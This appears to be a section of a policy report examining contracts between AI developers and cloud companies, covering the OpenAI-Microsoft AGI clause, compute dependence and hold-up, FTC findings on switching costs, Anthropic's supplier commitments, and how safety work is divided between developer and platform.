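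Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, came closer than the other commissioners to asking how the contracts affect a model's behaviour. She suggested that the FTC might later examine whether agreements between AI companies contain terms or design requirements that restrict users' speech. Her concern was censorship, but a contract could also impose safety testing or content filters. To find such terms, an authority would have to check what the contracts require of the model, even where the partner does not control the developer.

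Promoting competition could also improve or weaken safety. A developer with several cloud suppliers can more easily refuse when one of them wants an early release. But if it sells its models through all of them, more companies have to run the models securely and watch for misuse. Each may also lose customers to the others if its safeguards are stricter.

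## The AGI clause: contract rights that ended at a level of capability

The AGI clause gave OpenAI some power over Microsoft, whereas most of the contract rights covered so far did the reverse. From 2019, Microsoft could use OpenAI's technology only until OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). The clause was a group of terms, which the companies rewrote twice before dropping them in April 2026.

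### Why OpenAI limited the licence

When OpenAI (2019) announced Microsoft's first investment, it wrote that building a product was the most obvious way to cover the cost of compute but would change the company's focus. It planned instead to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. It also wrote that its mission required the economic benefits of AGI to be widely shared. Because the licence excluded AGI, the nonprofit would keep the most valuable technology and could decide who benefited from it.

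Exhibits from Musk's lawsuit contain similar ideas. According to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), a term sheet from August 2018 warned investors that it might be hard to know what role money would play after AGI. In October 2022, Altman texted Musk that OpenAI had needed a lot of capital while keeping a way to "give the AGI to humanity", and had seen no alternative to capping investors' profits. Musk described a stricter plan, testifying that the for-profit arm was to have a profit limit and to close once AGI was "figured out" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

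The cap limited what Microsoft could earn from its stake in OpenAI, but not what it could earn by putting OpenAI's models into its own software. Without the clause, Microsoft could have built an AGI into Windows and Office and kept all the profit from those products.

### Four versions of the terms

| Version | Test for AGI | Who could declare it | Who could contest it | What Microsoft would lose |
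|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's board | Microsoft, in court | Rights to AGI and later technology |
| 2023 | As in 2019, plus the ability to generate about $100 billion in profits | OpenAI's board | Microsoft, in court; any further say is unclear | Probably rights to technology that met both tests |
| October 2025 | Not announced | OpenAI | An independent expert panel had to verify it | Exclusivity, the revenue share and rights to research |
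| April 2026 | None announced | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing; rights and payments end on fixed dates |

The first contract, from 2019, became public only in 2026, as a trial exhibit. It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). OpenAI had used nearly the same words in its 2018 charter, but its announcement of the Microsoft deal described an AGI as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person. A system might meet one definition and not the other. For example, a scientific adviser with expert knowledge of many fields might fit the announcement's description, but if it needed constant direction it would not be highly autonomous, as the contract required. A system that did most office and factory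 work better than people might meet the contract's definition without being a world expert in anything.

The Information reported that Microsoft had access to the technology through 2030 unless OpenAI's board decided that AGI had arrived. Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this condition in 2019, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy.

In 2023, Microsoft's third investment agreement with OpenAI, after those of 2019 and 2021, added a financial test for AGI, known as "sufficient AGI". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes The Information's account of documents that OpenAI had given investors. According to those documents, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

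Some later accounts left out the word "ability". heise online's *General artificial intelligence*, for example, describes a model that actually generates $100 billion. Past profits can be checked in a company's accounts, but the board would have had to rely on forecasts to judge an ability. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*. If the test required profits already earned, OpenAI would almost certainly have failed it until after 2030, when Microsoft's access was due to end anyway.

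Reports also conflict on what Microsoft would have lost. One source told The Information that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that Musk's lawyer said at the trial that the 2023 terms had extended Microsoft's access to include AGI. But Piedmont Exedra reported from the same hearing that Microsoft gained those rights only in the 2025 restructuring.

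These accounts would be consistent if, under the 2023 terms, Microsoft kept its rights to an AGI that met the old definition and lost them only when a system also passed the profit test. If nobody expected a system to pass both tests before 2030, Microsoft would in practice have kept its rights to everything until then. This is an inference from the name "sufficient AGI" and the dates, and the actual terms may differ.

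From October 2025, OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel had to verify the declaration. The companies did not announce who would sit on the panel or how they would choose its members. If the panel agreed, Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights to the technology and its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's API through Azure, and OpenAI would stop paying it a share of revenue. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails" that the companies did not describe.

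Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research, which included models meant only for internal use, would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. After verification, OpenAI could have used a very capable model internally without giving Microsoft access. Of the rights that still depended on AGI, this one had the most effect on who held the most advanced systems.

On 27 February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. In April, OpenAI announced that Microsoft's licence would be non-exclusive and run through 2032, and that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), which analyses Microsoft for business customers, took this phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. Field (2026), in *Microsoft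 and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead*, reported that the panel had also been dropped.

They are probably right, but the phrase refers only to the payments. OpenAI did not mention Microsoft's rights to research in the April announcement, so outsiders cannot tell whether those rights still end in 2030 or could end earlier.

The companies seem to have dropped the clause while settling a separate dispute. OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft was concerned that this would breach their Azure contract, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. Altman and Nadella reportedly negotiated the new terms themselves over a few weeks. There is no public sign that anyone first assessed how useful the clause was as a safeguard.

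### The bar on Microsoft building AGI

The nonprofit's right to keep AGI would have been worth much less if Microsoft could have used OpenAI's methods to build AGI on its own. Until October 2025, the agreements restricted Microsoft from doing so. That month, OpenAI announced that Microsoft could "now independently pursue AGI alone or in partnership with third parties". OpenAI did not explain how the earlier restriction had worked.

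The one remaining limit applied if Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared it. Microsoft's models would then be subject to compute thresholds, which OpenAI described as significantly larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time, without giving a number. The thresholds were presumably ceilings on the size of a training run. Training compute grows with the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens, so a ceiling a hundred times higher than the compute used to train an existing model would let Microsoft use ten times as many weights and ten times as many tokens.

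The threshold applied only to models that used OpenAI's intellectual property. This gave Microsoft another reason to build models from scratch, besides the savings it expected. By June 2026, according to Dellinger (2026) in *Microsoft's AI Chief Insists He's Not Posting Thirst Traps on Main*, Microsoft had decided to show that it could achieve superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) on its own. Sweezy also linked Microsoft's new models to its freedom to compete with OpenAI directly. The April announcement does not mention the thresholds, so it is unclear whether they still apply.

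### What the $92 billion was

The $100 billion profit test is easy to confuse with a $92 billion figure from the trial. That figure comes from a memo about the OpenAI investment that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent to Microsoft's board in January 2023. GeekWire described it as the projected return on a total investment of $13 billion, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) called it a target, and other accounts call it a cap on Microsoft's profit.

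Both descriptions have some basis. Luciano-Adams gives the contractual term, "target redemption amount". Each investor in OpenAI's capped-profit company had one, and once OpenAI had paid them all, the remaining profits would go to the nonprofit. The $92 billion was therefore the most Microsoft could receive under the formula as it stood in 2023. The memo gave the same figure as the projected return, but Microsoft could not count on receiving it, and Nadella told Musk's lawyer that he could just as well write down "zero" or "negative".

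The cap was also set to rise by 20% a year from 2025, on top of an adjustment for inflation. Four such increases would take $92 billion to about $191 billion before inflation. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, calculated that OpenAI would have to make $275 billion to pay every investor's target. The nonprofit's own target was $6.08 billion, or about 2% of the total. Each annual increase would have left less for the nonprofit after the investors were paid.

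The cap and the profit test seem to be related, since the $100 billion was the maximum owed to the earliest investors and Microsoft was the largest of them. It is unclear whether the test rose at the same rate as the cap, but if it did, the threshold for AGI would have passed $200 billion after four increases. Even at $100 billion, the test changed the purpose of the clause. In 2019 OpenAI had set AGI aside for the nonprofit whether or not its investors had made money, but under the 2023 test the nonprofit would have to wait until OpenAI could pay its earliest investors in full.

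The October 2025 restructuring replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares, so Microsoft's profit on its stake no longer has a ceiling. The separate cap that OpenAI announced in April 2026 applies to the revenue share. The Information put that cap at $38 billion, according to GeekWire.

### What Microsoft would pay to remove the clause

Even if OpenAI never declared AGI, the possibility that it might gave it something to bargain with. Suppose the licence is worth 10 a year to Microsoft and has five years left, so it is worth 50 in total. If there is a 20% chance that OpenAI will declare AGI now and end the licence at once, Microsoft's expected loss is

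0.2 × 5 × 10 = 10.

Microsoft should be willing to pay up to 10 to remove the clause. Like an insurance premium, the payment buys protection against a risk, so it isn't wasted if five years pass without an AGI.

The price depends on when the declaration might come. If it is equally likely at the start of each of the five years, Microsoft would lose 30 on average, and removing the clause would be worth only 6. If Microsoft would also have to spend 20 on rebuilding products that used OpenAI's models, an immediate declaration would cost it 70, and removing the clause would be worth 14.

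Microsoft could also sue OpenAI for bad faith, according to Windows Central, which reported that Microsoft was worried OpenAI might declare AGI prematurely. If a court had a 50% chance of restoring the licence, Microsoft's expected loss would fall from the original 10 to 5, plus legal costs and whatever it loses while it waits.

OpenAI had reasons to give up the clause in a trade. Windows Central's *Is AGI finally in OpenAI's grasp?* covered an earlier report that OpenAI might scrap it to secure more investment from Microsoft. If keeping the clause was worth 6 to OpenAI and removing it was worth 10 to Microsoft, both companies would gain from any price between 6 and 10. In the October 2025 deal, Microsoft got rights to models built after AGI, and Fortune (2025) wrote that it appeared to have won significant concessions. OpenAI got Microsoft's consent to its restructuring and more freedom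 to buy compute elsewhere. Because the companies settled everything together, nobody can say what Microsoft gave up for the clause alone.

Oddly, OpenAI and Microsoft fought hard over the clause in 2025, two years after the profit test had made AGI much harder to declare. If the test had cut the chance of losing the licence from 20% to 2%, the value of removing the clause would have fallen from 10 to 1. But the licence may have become far more valuable. If it was worth 100 a year, removing a 2% chance of losing it would again have been worth 10. Microsoft may also have doubted that a test based on "ability" would stop a board that wanted to declare AGI.

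### Whether such a clause protects a safety mission

The argument for the clause as a safeguard is that if an AGI could do great harm or great good, an organisation with a duty to humanity seems better suited to decide how people use it than a company with a duty to shareholders. The clause kept that decision with the nonprofit but did not require the nonprofit to decide well. OpenAI could have declared AGI, ended Microsoft's rights and released the same system itself the next day without any extra testing.

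The clause could work only if people could tell when AGI had been reached. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance at "most economically valuable work", which can be measured in more than one way. If an economy has 100 kinds of task and a model beats people at 55 of them, but those 55 account for only 35% of wages, the model meets the definition by number of tasks but not by their value. In 2024 OpenAI showed employees a scale with five levels of AI: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators, and systems that can do the work of a whole organisation. The scale did not settle which systems would count as AGI. The Decoder matched the charter's definition to the fifth level, but Fortune (2024) asked whether a level-four system that helped to invent a cure for cancer might already count. Researchers at Google DeepMind had published a quite different scale.

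The profit test set a numerical threshold, but profit is a poor measure of danger. A company could earn $100 billion from a reliable office assistant that posed little risk, and nothing from a system that could help someone make a biological weapon, if the company rightly chose not to sell it. Under the 2023 terms, the assistant might have helped to end Microsoft's rights, while the dangerous system might not have affected them.

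The clause also depended on someone deciding honestly whether AGI had been reached, and OpenAI's board had a stake in the answer because declaring AGI could free the company from its largest partner. The board was also not entirely independent of Microsoft, whose chief executive, Nadella, had helped to vet the board that would rule on Microsoft's licence. When Altman and others at OpenAI sought his views on new directors in November 2023, he objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Nadella testified that OpenAI's board could have ignored him.

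The expert panel of 2025 only partly solved the problem. It could reject a declaration of AGI that OpenAI made too early, but the published terms gave it no power to act if OpenAI made no declaration. If OpenAI had built an AGI and chosen not to declare it, perhaps to avoid new regulation, the panel would have had nothing to verify.

A clause like this can also distort research. If OpenAI's scientists publish a definition of AGI, either company's lawyers can quote it in a dispute. A definition that is easy to meet would help OpenAI end the licence, and a stricter one would help Microsoft keep it. OpenAI might therefore prefer not to publish one. WIRED reported in 2025 on a "Five Levels" paper that OpenAI had not released. That is consistent with such a motive but doesn't establish it, since companies also leave papers unpublished for other reasons, such as poor quality.

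Finally, the argument depends on the clause surviving until AGI arrived, and this is its weakest point. OpenAI and Microsoft could change the clause whenever both agreed. The closer AGI seemed, the more Microsoft would pay to remove it, and OpenAI needed more and more money for compute. If the clause was meant to protect the public, removing it should have required the consent of someone other than the two companies.

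### What fixed dates replaced

The nonprofit lost most of this protection in October 2025, six months before the clause disappeared. Microsoft gained rights to AGI models through 2032, so a declaration of AGI could no longer reserve those models for the nonprofit. It would mainly have changed sales rights and payments. A declaration could still have ended Microsoft's rights to research, including internal models. If Microsoft now keeps those rights until 2030 regardless of AGI, their extension is the nonprofit's largest loss under the April 2026 terms.

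The April terms also removed an occasion for outsiders to examine how capable OpenAI's best system was. Field points out that OpenAI may now never have to announce that it has reached AGI. The public might not have learned much from the panel anyway, because the companies never promised to publish its findings. But the fixed dates removed OpenAI's financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft's reason to resist. OpenAI's researchers can now propose a definition of AGI with less risk that it will decide a contract dispute. For Microsoft's customers, a product built on an OpenAI model no longer depends on a board's opinion about AGI.

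OpenAI's leaders still want to use capability as a trigger. In November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence becomes, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Unlike the AGI clause, this would tie a level of capability to precautions. It would also reverse the incentive, because OpenAI could gain under the clause by declaring that it had reached a threshold, whereas a laboratory that must stop and add safeguards at each threshold gains by denying that it has reached one.

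## Dependence: compute, revenue and the ability to leave

Even if OpenAI had used the AGI clause to end Microsoft's rights, it would still have needed somewhere to train its models. A developer can have the legal right to leave a partner but be unable to because no other company can supply enough compute in time. The partner may also be unable to leave if the developer has become one of its largest customers.

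### Dependence and control

One party depends on another when it needs something that it cannot readily get from anyone else. Dependence can exist without control. A shop in a town with one electricity supplier depends on that supplier, but the supplier has no say in what the shop sells. Conversely, a parent company can control a subsidiary that needs nothing from it.

In a 1962 article on power and dependence, the sociologist Richard Emerson proposed that A depends on B more the more A wants something B can provide, and less the more easily A can get it elsewhere. B's power over A is then equal to A's dependence on B:

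P(B over A) = D(A on B).

Two companies can depend on each other, and each can then have a great deal of power over the other. Emerson listed four ways for a weaker party to restore the balance. It can care less about what the stronger party provides, find other sources, make itself more valuable to the stronger party, or join with others so that the stronger party has fewer alternatives. OpenAI has mainly found other sources, and it has also become a customer that Microsoft would struggle to replace.

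Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik applied similar reasoning to organisations in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). They asked how important a resource is, how much discretion the supplier has over who gets it, and how many other suppliers there are. A resource can be important because an organisation spends a lot on it, or because the organisation can't operate without it. Electricity may be only 2% of a shop's costs, but the shop can't open without it. Compute is important to Anthropic in both ways, because Anthropic spends more than half of its revenue on it and Claude can't run without it.

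Pfeffer and Salancik argued that organisations tend to comply with the demands of those they depend on. OpenAI's pursuit of $100 million in revenue in 2022, apparently to secure Microsoft's next investment, fits that pattern.

### Hold-up

A company can become dependent on a partner after signing a contract. In a 1978 article, the economists Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian gave the example of a printer that installs a press for a publisher, which pays $5,500 a day to use it. The next-best customer would pay only $3,500. Once the press is in place, the publisher can cut its payment by almost $2,000 a day, and the printer will still do better by staying. This is called hold-up, which means using a partner's lack of alternatives to extract better terms after the partner has made an investment it cannot move.

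Suppose a developer could spend 10 on fitting a model to one cloud's chips. The fitted model would be worth 16 on that cloud and 2 anywhere else. After the developer has spent the money, the two companies bargain over how to divide the 16. Staying together is worth 14 more than parting, and if they split that gain evenly, the developer gets

2 + ½(16 − 2) = 9.

The developer foresees this and does not invest, so the two companies miss a net gain of 6. Now suppose a second cloud, with similar chips, raises the model's outside value to 6. The developer gets

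6 + ½(16 − 6) = 11,

and it invests. The first cloud company receives 5 instead of nothing, so it is better off because its customer could leave. Any outside value above 4 would be enough.

The first cloud company could also solve the problem by paying part of the cost in advance. If it paid 2 of the 10, the developer would spend 8 to get 9, and the cloud company would keep 5 after its contribution. Fixing the price of compute could work too, but chips improve so quickly that a price set for seven years may suit neither side after two years.

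Klein and colleagues thought that the risk of hold-up often leads companies to merge. Their best-known case was General Motors' purchase of Fisher Body. They said Fisher had exploited a long contract to supply GM with car bodies. The economist Ronald Coase later studied the history and concluded that no such hold-up had occurred. Companies have good reason in theory to fear hold-up, but it is much harder to show that one has happened.

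A cloud company takes a similar risk when it builds data centres for one developer, but it may have more options if the partnership fails. In a document that FTC staff examined, one cloud company reasoned that it would at least recover its capital spending if its partner ran out of money, because it could resell the capacity or use it itself. A model fitted to one company's chips is harder to reuse elsewhere.

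### What FTC staff found about discounts, commitments and switching

Cloud companies gave their partners some discounts significantly larger than certain publicly advertised ones. For comparison, FTC staff noted that Google publicly offered about 56% off some AI chips for a three-year commitment. Staff did not study the discounts other large customers negotiated privately, so they could not tell how unusual the partners' terms were.

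A discount lowers the developer's compute bill but also makes leaving more expensive. A developer that pays 50 for compute with a list price of 100 would pay 30 more for the same compute at a second cloud that charges 80.

Under the spending commitments of 2023 and 2024, AI developers agreed to spend roughly the whole investment on the investor's cloud services. According to the public reports that staff collected, Anthropic promised to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon, which had first invested $4 billion, and at least $3 billion with Google, which had invested $2.55 billion. Internal documents suggest that several of the companies saw the investment and the cloud contract as linked, and one cloud company listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for a partnership. However, at least one cloud company said publicly that separate teams had negotiated the two.

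Such an investment can cost a cloud company less than the amount invested. Suppose the company invests 4, the developer spends it all on the company's cloud, and supplying that compute costs the company 2.5. The company has then given up 2.5 for shares worth 4. It saves this money only if the developer would otherwise have bought its compute elsewhere. If the developer would have bought the same compute from the company anyway, the shares cost the full 4.

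Spending commitments also make switching costly, because a developer that moves its work must still pay the old supplier. Staff thought developers might accept longer commitments than they wanted because the cloud companies offered the commitments together with investment. A developer might also have to pay egress fees for moving its stored data out of a cloud.

Technical barriers also make leaving harder. Programs need Amazon's Neuron software to use its AI chips, and Neuron works only with those chips. A developer that had built its systems around them would have to change both its cloud provider and its code to leave. Cloud companies understood the value of this dependence, and at least one saw its partnership as a way to keep a major developer from training its models solely on a competitor's chips.

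OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Azure, and staff suggested that it was still moving them 17 months later. Their evidence is a change labelled "move to azure" in the public code for GPT-2, one of OpenAI's older models. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI may have moved its important systems much earlier and left old public code until last.

Staff wrote that the partnerships "could" increase switching costs but did not measure any increase. Commissioner Ferguson told readers to treat this part of the report with scepticism. Since then OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest developers, have both added several suppliers, so the barriers did not lock them in. A smaller developer might not be able to afford software that runs on several kinds of chip.

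### How Microsoft's exclusivity ended

Exclusivity is a contract term that reserves a supply, licence or sales channel for one partner. A customer with an exclusive supplier can't end a shortage by paying another supplier more. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019, and in January 2023 it announced that Azure would run all of OpenAI's research, products and API services. OpenAI had difficulty with both the amount of compute and its price. In July 2024 Microsoft told investors that it did not have enough AI capacity, and in October The Information reported that OpenAI's leaders thought Microsoft was too slow to supply servers.

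In January 2025 Microsoft accepted a right of first refusal instead. OpenAI could seek new capacity from another company, but Microsoft could take the business by offering to supply that capacity. Such a right can deter rivals from bidding. Suppose a rival would spend $1 million preparing a bid that would earn it $3 million if it won. If it expects Microsoft to match four bids in five, its expected earnings are 0.2 × $3 million = $0.6 million, which is less than the bid costs, so it doesn't bid. If it expects Microsoft to match only two in five, its expected earnings are $1.8 million, so it does. Because Microsoft was short of capacity, the right probably deterred fewer rivals than it would have if Microsoft had idle data centres. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reports that OpenAI made a deal that summer to run services on Google's cloud.

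Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal in October 2025, and OpenAI promised to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. Exclusivity would give Microsoft all of OpenAI's business, whatever its size, while the commitment gives it a fixed amount, which is worth more than exclusivity if OpenAI grows slowly, provided that OpenAI can pay. By the end of 2025, OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, or about $281 billion.

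Microsoft still had the exclusive right to sell OpenAI's API through Azure, although OpenAI could offer its other products on any cloud. In February 2026 OpenAI and Amazon announced a deal that tested this arrangement. Amazon would be the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing teams of AI agents. OpenAI would also use 2 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips, and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion.

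A business that runs agents on Frontier through Amazon is using OpenAI's models through Amazon, and Microsoft's right over the API reserved something close to that for Azure. According to Foley, Microsoft signalled that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action. The disagreement may have depended on whether Frontier counted as an API product, but the companies have not published the contract.

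Microsoft had reasons not to sue even if its case was good. It owned roughly 27% of OpenAI, so its shares would have lost roughly 27 cents in value for every dollar OpenAI paid in damages. It was also counting on OpenAI for nearly half of its future cloud orders, and a lawsuit that frightened off OpenAI's other investors could have put those orders at risk.

The companies settled the matter in April 2026, when Microsoft agreed that OpenAI could sell all its products on any cloud. Microsoft remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner and, with some exceptions, gets OpenAI's products first. It also stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue from selling OpenAI's models on Azure. That share had been 20%, according to The Information's reporting as summarised by The Decoder.

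Foley thinks the new terms mostly officially approved what OpenAI was already doing. That is true of its use of other clouds, but permission to sell every product everywhere went further than its existing deals. Her colleague David Berry expects both companies to become less locked in. He says Microsoft can choose among the best models, while OpenAI has to be among the best to attract cloud companies.

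OpenAI is still not free to move all its business. Suppose it needs 100 units of compute a year and has committed to buying 60 from Microsoft. It can buy the other 40 elsewhere, but only 10 if its needs fall to 70, so the commitment restricts it most when business is bad. It is also unclear whether Amazon still has the exclusive right to distribute Frontier, because the April announcement concerned what Microsoft would permit and did not mention Amazon's contract.

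### How much Microsoft depends on OpenAI

OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue. Bishop found that this was more than Microsoft earned from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licences for PCs and Surface devices.

*"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) gives a much higher figure, based on an analysis of Microsoft's filings. Both figures can be right, because the lower one is a share of all revenue and the higher one is a share of AI revenue. If $10 billion were 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue in the September quarter, the total would be about $14.3 billion. The remaining $4.3 billion would come from customers other than OpenAI, including Copilot subscribers and businesses that rent AI chips and models on Azure.

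The result depends heavily on that remainder. OpenAI's share would be 56% if other customers brought in $8 billion, and 77% if they brought in $3 billion. It would be more than half unless they brought in over $10 billion a quarter. The estimate also dates from August, before the September quarter ended, so it is plausible but unconfirmed, and it depends on what counts as AI revenue.

"Depends entirely" in the title could also mean two things. Microsoft earns money from OpenAI as a customer and from other customers who use OpenAI's models, for example in Copilot. Microsoft can reduce its dependence on the models by using its own or Anthropic's, as it has begun to do, but better models of its own would not replace OpenAI's payments for compute.

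If OpenAI stopped paying while compute was scarce, Microsoft could probably rent the capacity to someone else quickly. But OpenAI is most likely to stop paying if demand for AI falls sharply, and then other developers would also want less compute. The resale value that reassured the cloud company in the FTC's evidence could therefore disappear when the company needed it. Even so, a company could keep operating after losing 11% of its revenue, whereas OpenAI could not run ChatGPT for a day without compute.

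### What Anthropic told investors about its suppliers

Anthropic told investors in its 2026 registration statement that its ability to develop and run its best models depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute", as Forlini reported. It warned that Amazon, Google and Microsoft also need compute for their own AI products and could give those products priority.

The table compares the size of Anthropic's promises for each side. Sean calculated the yearly averages by spreading each contract's minimum evenly over its term. The next column compares these averages with four times Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The last column uses calculations by Cape Fear Advisors.

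| Cloud company | Anthropic's average yearly minimum | Share of Anthropic's revenue | Share of the cloud company's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Alphabet) | $16.5 billion | 24% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | $11.0 billion | 16% | 1.5% |
| Microsoft | $6.7 billion | 10% | 2.1% |

Anthropic has committed about half of its current revenue to the three companies, but each of them gets less than 5% of its revenue from those commitments. This comparison understates the cloud companies' dependence because their total revenue includes advertising, shopping and office software. Anthropic's $110 billion commitment is about 19% of the backlog at Amazon's cloud business.

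Amazon also has far more at stake as a shareholder than as a supplier. A 10% fall in the value of its $238.7 billion holding would cost it about $24 billion, more than Anthropic's minimum payments for two years. If Amazon used its position as a supplier to charge Anthropic more, it could lose more on its shares than it gained. Its shareholding probably protects Anthropic from such pressure better than any term in the contract, but only while Amazon keeps the shares.

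Anthropic can't easily get out of these minimums. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), it can end the agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach. Amazon has also promised up to $15 billion in further financing, in steps of $5 billion, each released when Anthropic reaches a compute-capacity milestone under their commercial agreements. The link between investment and cloud business that FTC staff found in 2024 therefore remains and is now written into the financing terms.

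Anthropic's contracts with SpaceXAI, part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, work differently. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion through 2029, but either company can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. Once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, which is more than the average annual minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined. Anthropic can leave easily, but it could also lose a very large supplier on short notice, and that supplier's owner has Grok models that compete with Claude.

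Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counts "at least" $389.9 billion pledged to these four suppliers. But that total includes the full $120.5 billion for SpaceXAI, which is a maximum. The firm minimums for the three cloud companies were $269.4 billion in the same October filing, and a November amendment raised them to $276.2 billion.

Anthropic's customers have committed to pay it much less than it has committed to pay its suppliers. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. In June Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, while its compute and infrastructure commitments required it to pay $69.8 billion in the twelve months from the end of September. It has begun offering businesses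 lower prices in exchange for fixed minimums over several years, the kind of contract it has with its own suppliers.

Buying less compute in advance is also a financial risk, because a developer whose long-term contracts don't cover its needs may have to spend heavily on short-term capacity. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the loss to short-term purchases of capacity. Those purchases may have helped Anthropic earn revenue it would otherwise have turned away, so the loss alone doesn't show that they were a mistake.

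### Independence through several clouds

Anthropic has tried to avoid relying on any one company. It runs Claude on four kinds of chip, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and has written software to divide work among them. It told investors that this had taken "years of significant investment". In the earlier example, a second cloud leaves the developer with a profit of 1, so it could spend at most 1 on making its model portable without losing money. Anthropic can spread the cost of portability over $17 billion of revenue a quarter, which few developers could do.

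Google's chips are also less closely tied to Google's cloud than in January 2025, when the only way to use them was to rent them there. Anthropic has since arranged to use more of them from 2028 to 2031, through Google and other suppliers, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion. It could therefore leave Google's cloud without rewriting all the software it has written for these chips, but it would still depend on Google to design the next generation.

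A second supplier gives a developer an alternative only if that supplier has spare capacity. Suppose a developer needs 100 units of compute and buys 40, 35 and 25 from three cloud providers. If the largest stops supplying it and the other two can add only 5 units between them, the developer loses 35% of its compute. Several suppliers can therefore each be indispensable during a shortage. If they had enough idle capacity, they would compete to replace one another, and the developer would depend much less on any one of them.

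Each cloud company Anthropic adds is also a rival that can see part of how customers use Claude. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*, found that Anthropic pays cloud companies fees on nearly half of its sales. But Anthropic plans to contract directly with those customers, which should make it easier to keep them if one cloud stopped offering Claude. Because the cloud companies also compete with one another, Google and Microsoft would have a reason to offer Anthropic better terms if Amazon treated it badly, at least for new business.

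Anthropic's plan to lease equipment and set up its own data centres would reduce its reliance on cloud companies, but it brings in other powerful suppliers, including Broadcom. The notes that Broadcom accepts in place of rent carry 9% interest, and Rijo found that the rate rises to 13% during the contract's "Breach Period". Unlike the cloud companies, Broadcom does not sell a competing chatbot, so it has less reason to want Anthropic's models to fall behind.

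On balance, using several clouds has made it harder for any one provider to extract concessions from Anthropic, but has left Anthropic dependent on them as a group. No single supplier appears able to decide what Anthropic builds, so this dependence does not amount to control. OpenAI has also moved from relying on one supplier, which could restrict where it bought compute, to using several, and it has promised them very large sums.

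Those promises can still affect safety decisions, because a developer must pay whether or not it has a new model to sell. Anthropic must pay $69.8 billion within a year, or about $5.8 billion a month. If it held back a model for three months of extra testing, it would owe about $17 billion in that time and have to pay it from existing sales or savings. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before it sold shares to the public, so it could afford such a delay, but a developer with similar commitments and much less cash might not be able to.

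## Safety work on a shared model: testing, monitoring and security

Safety work on a model continues after it has been tested and released. While customers use the model, someone has to filter dangerous requests, look for misuse and stop thieves from copying the weights. When a platform company sells the model, it takes over some of this work from the developer, and customers may not know which company is doing it.

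### Three senses of responsibility

Suppose a criminal used Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, to write extortion letters to hospitals. The criminal caused most of the harm, though Anthropic trained the model and Amazon ran it. Both companies had promised to work against such harm, Anthropic in its usage policy and Amazon by agreeing to check suspicious traffic. But their ability to prevent it differed. Amazon could have read the exchanges and closed the account. Anthropic could have trained the model or built its filters differently beforehand, but it could not have seen the letters.

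Calling a company "responsible" can therefore mean that it helped cause a harm, that it had promised to prevent the harm, or that it could have prevented it. Safety is most at risk when one company has promised to prevent a harm that only the other company can prevent.

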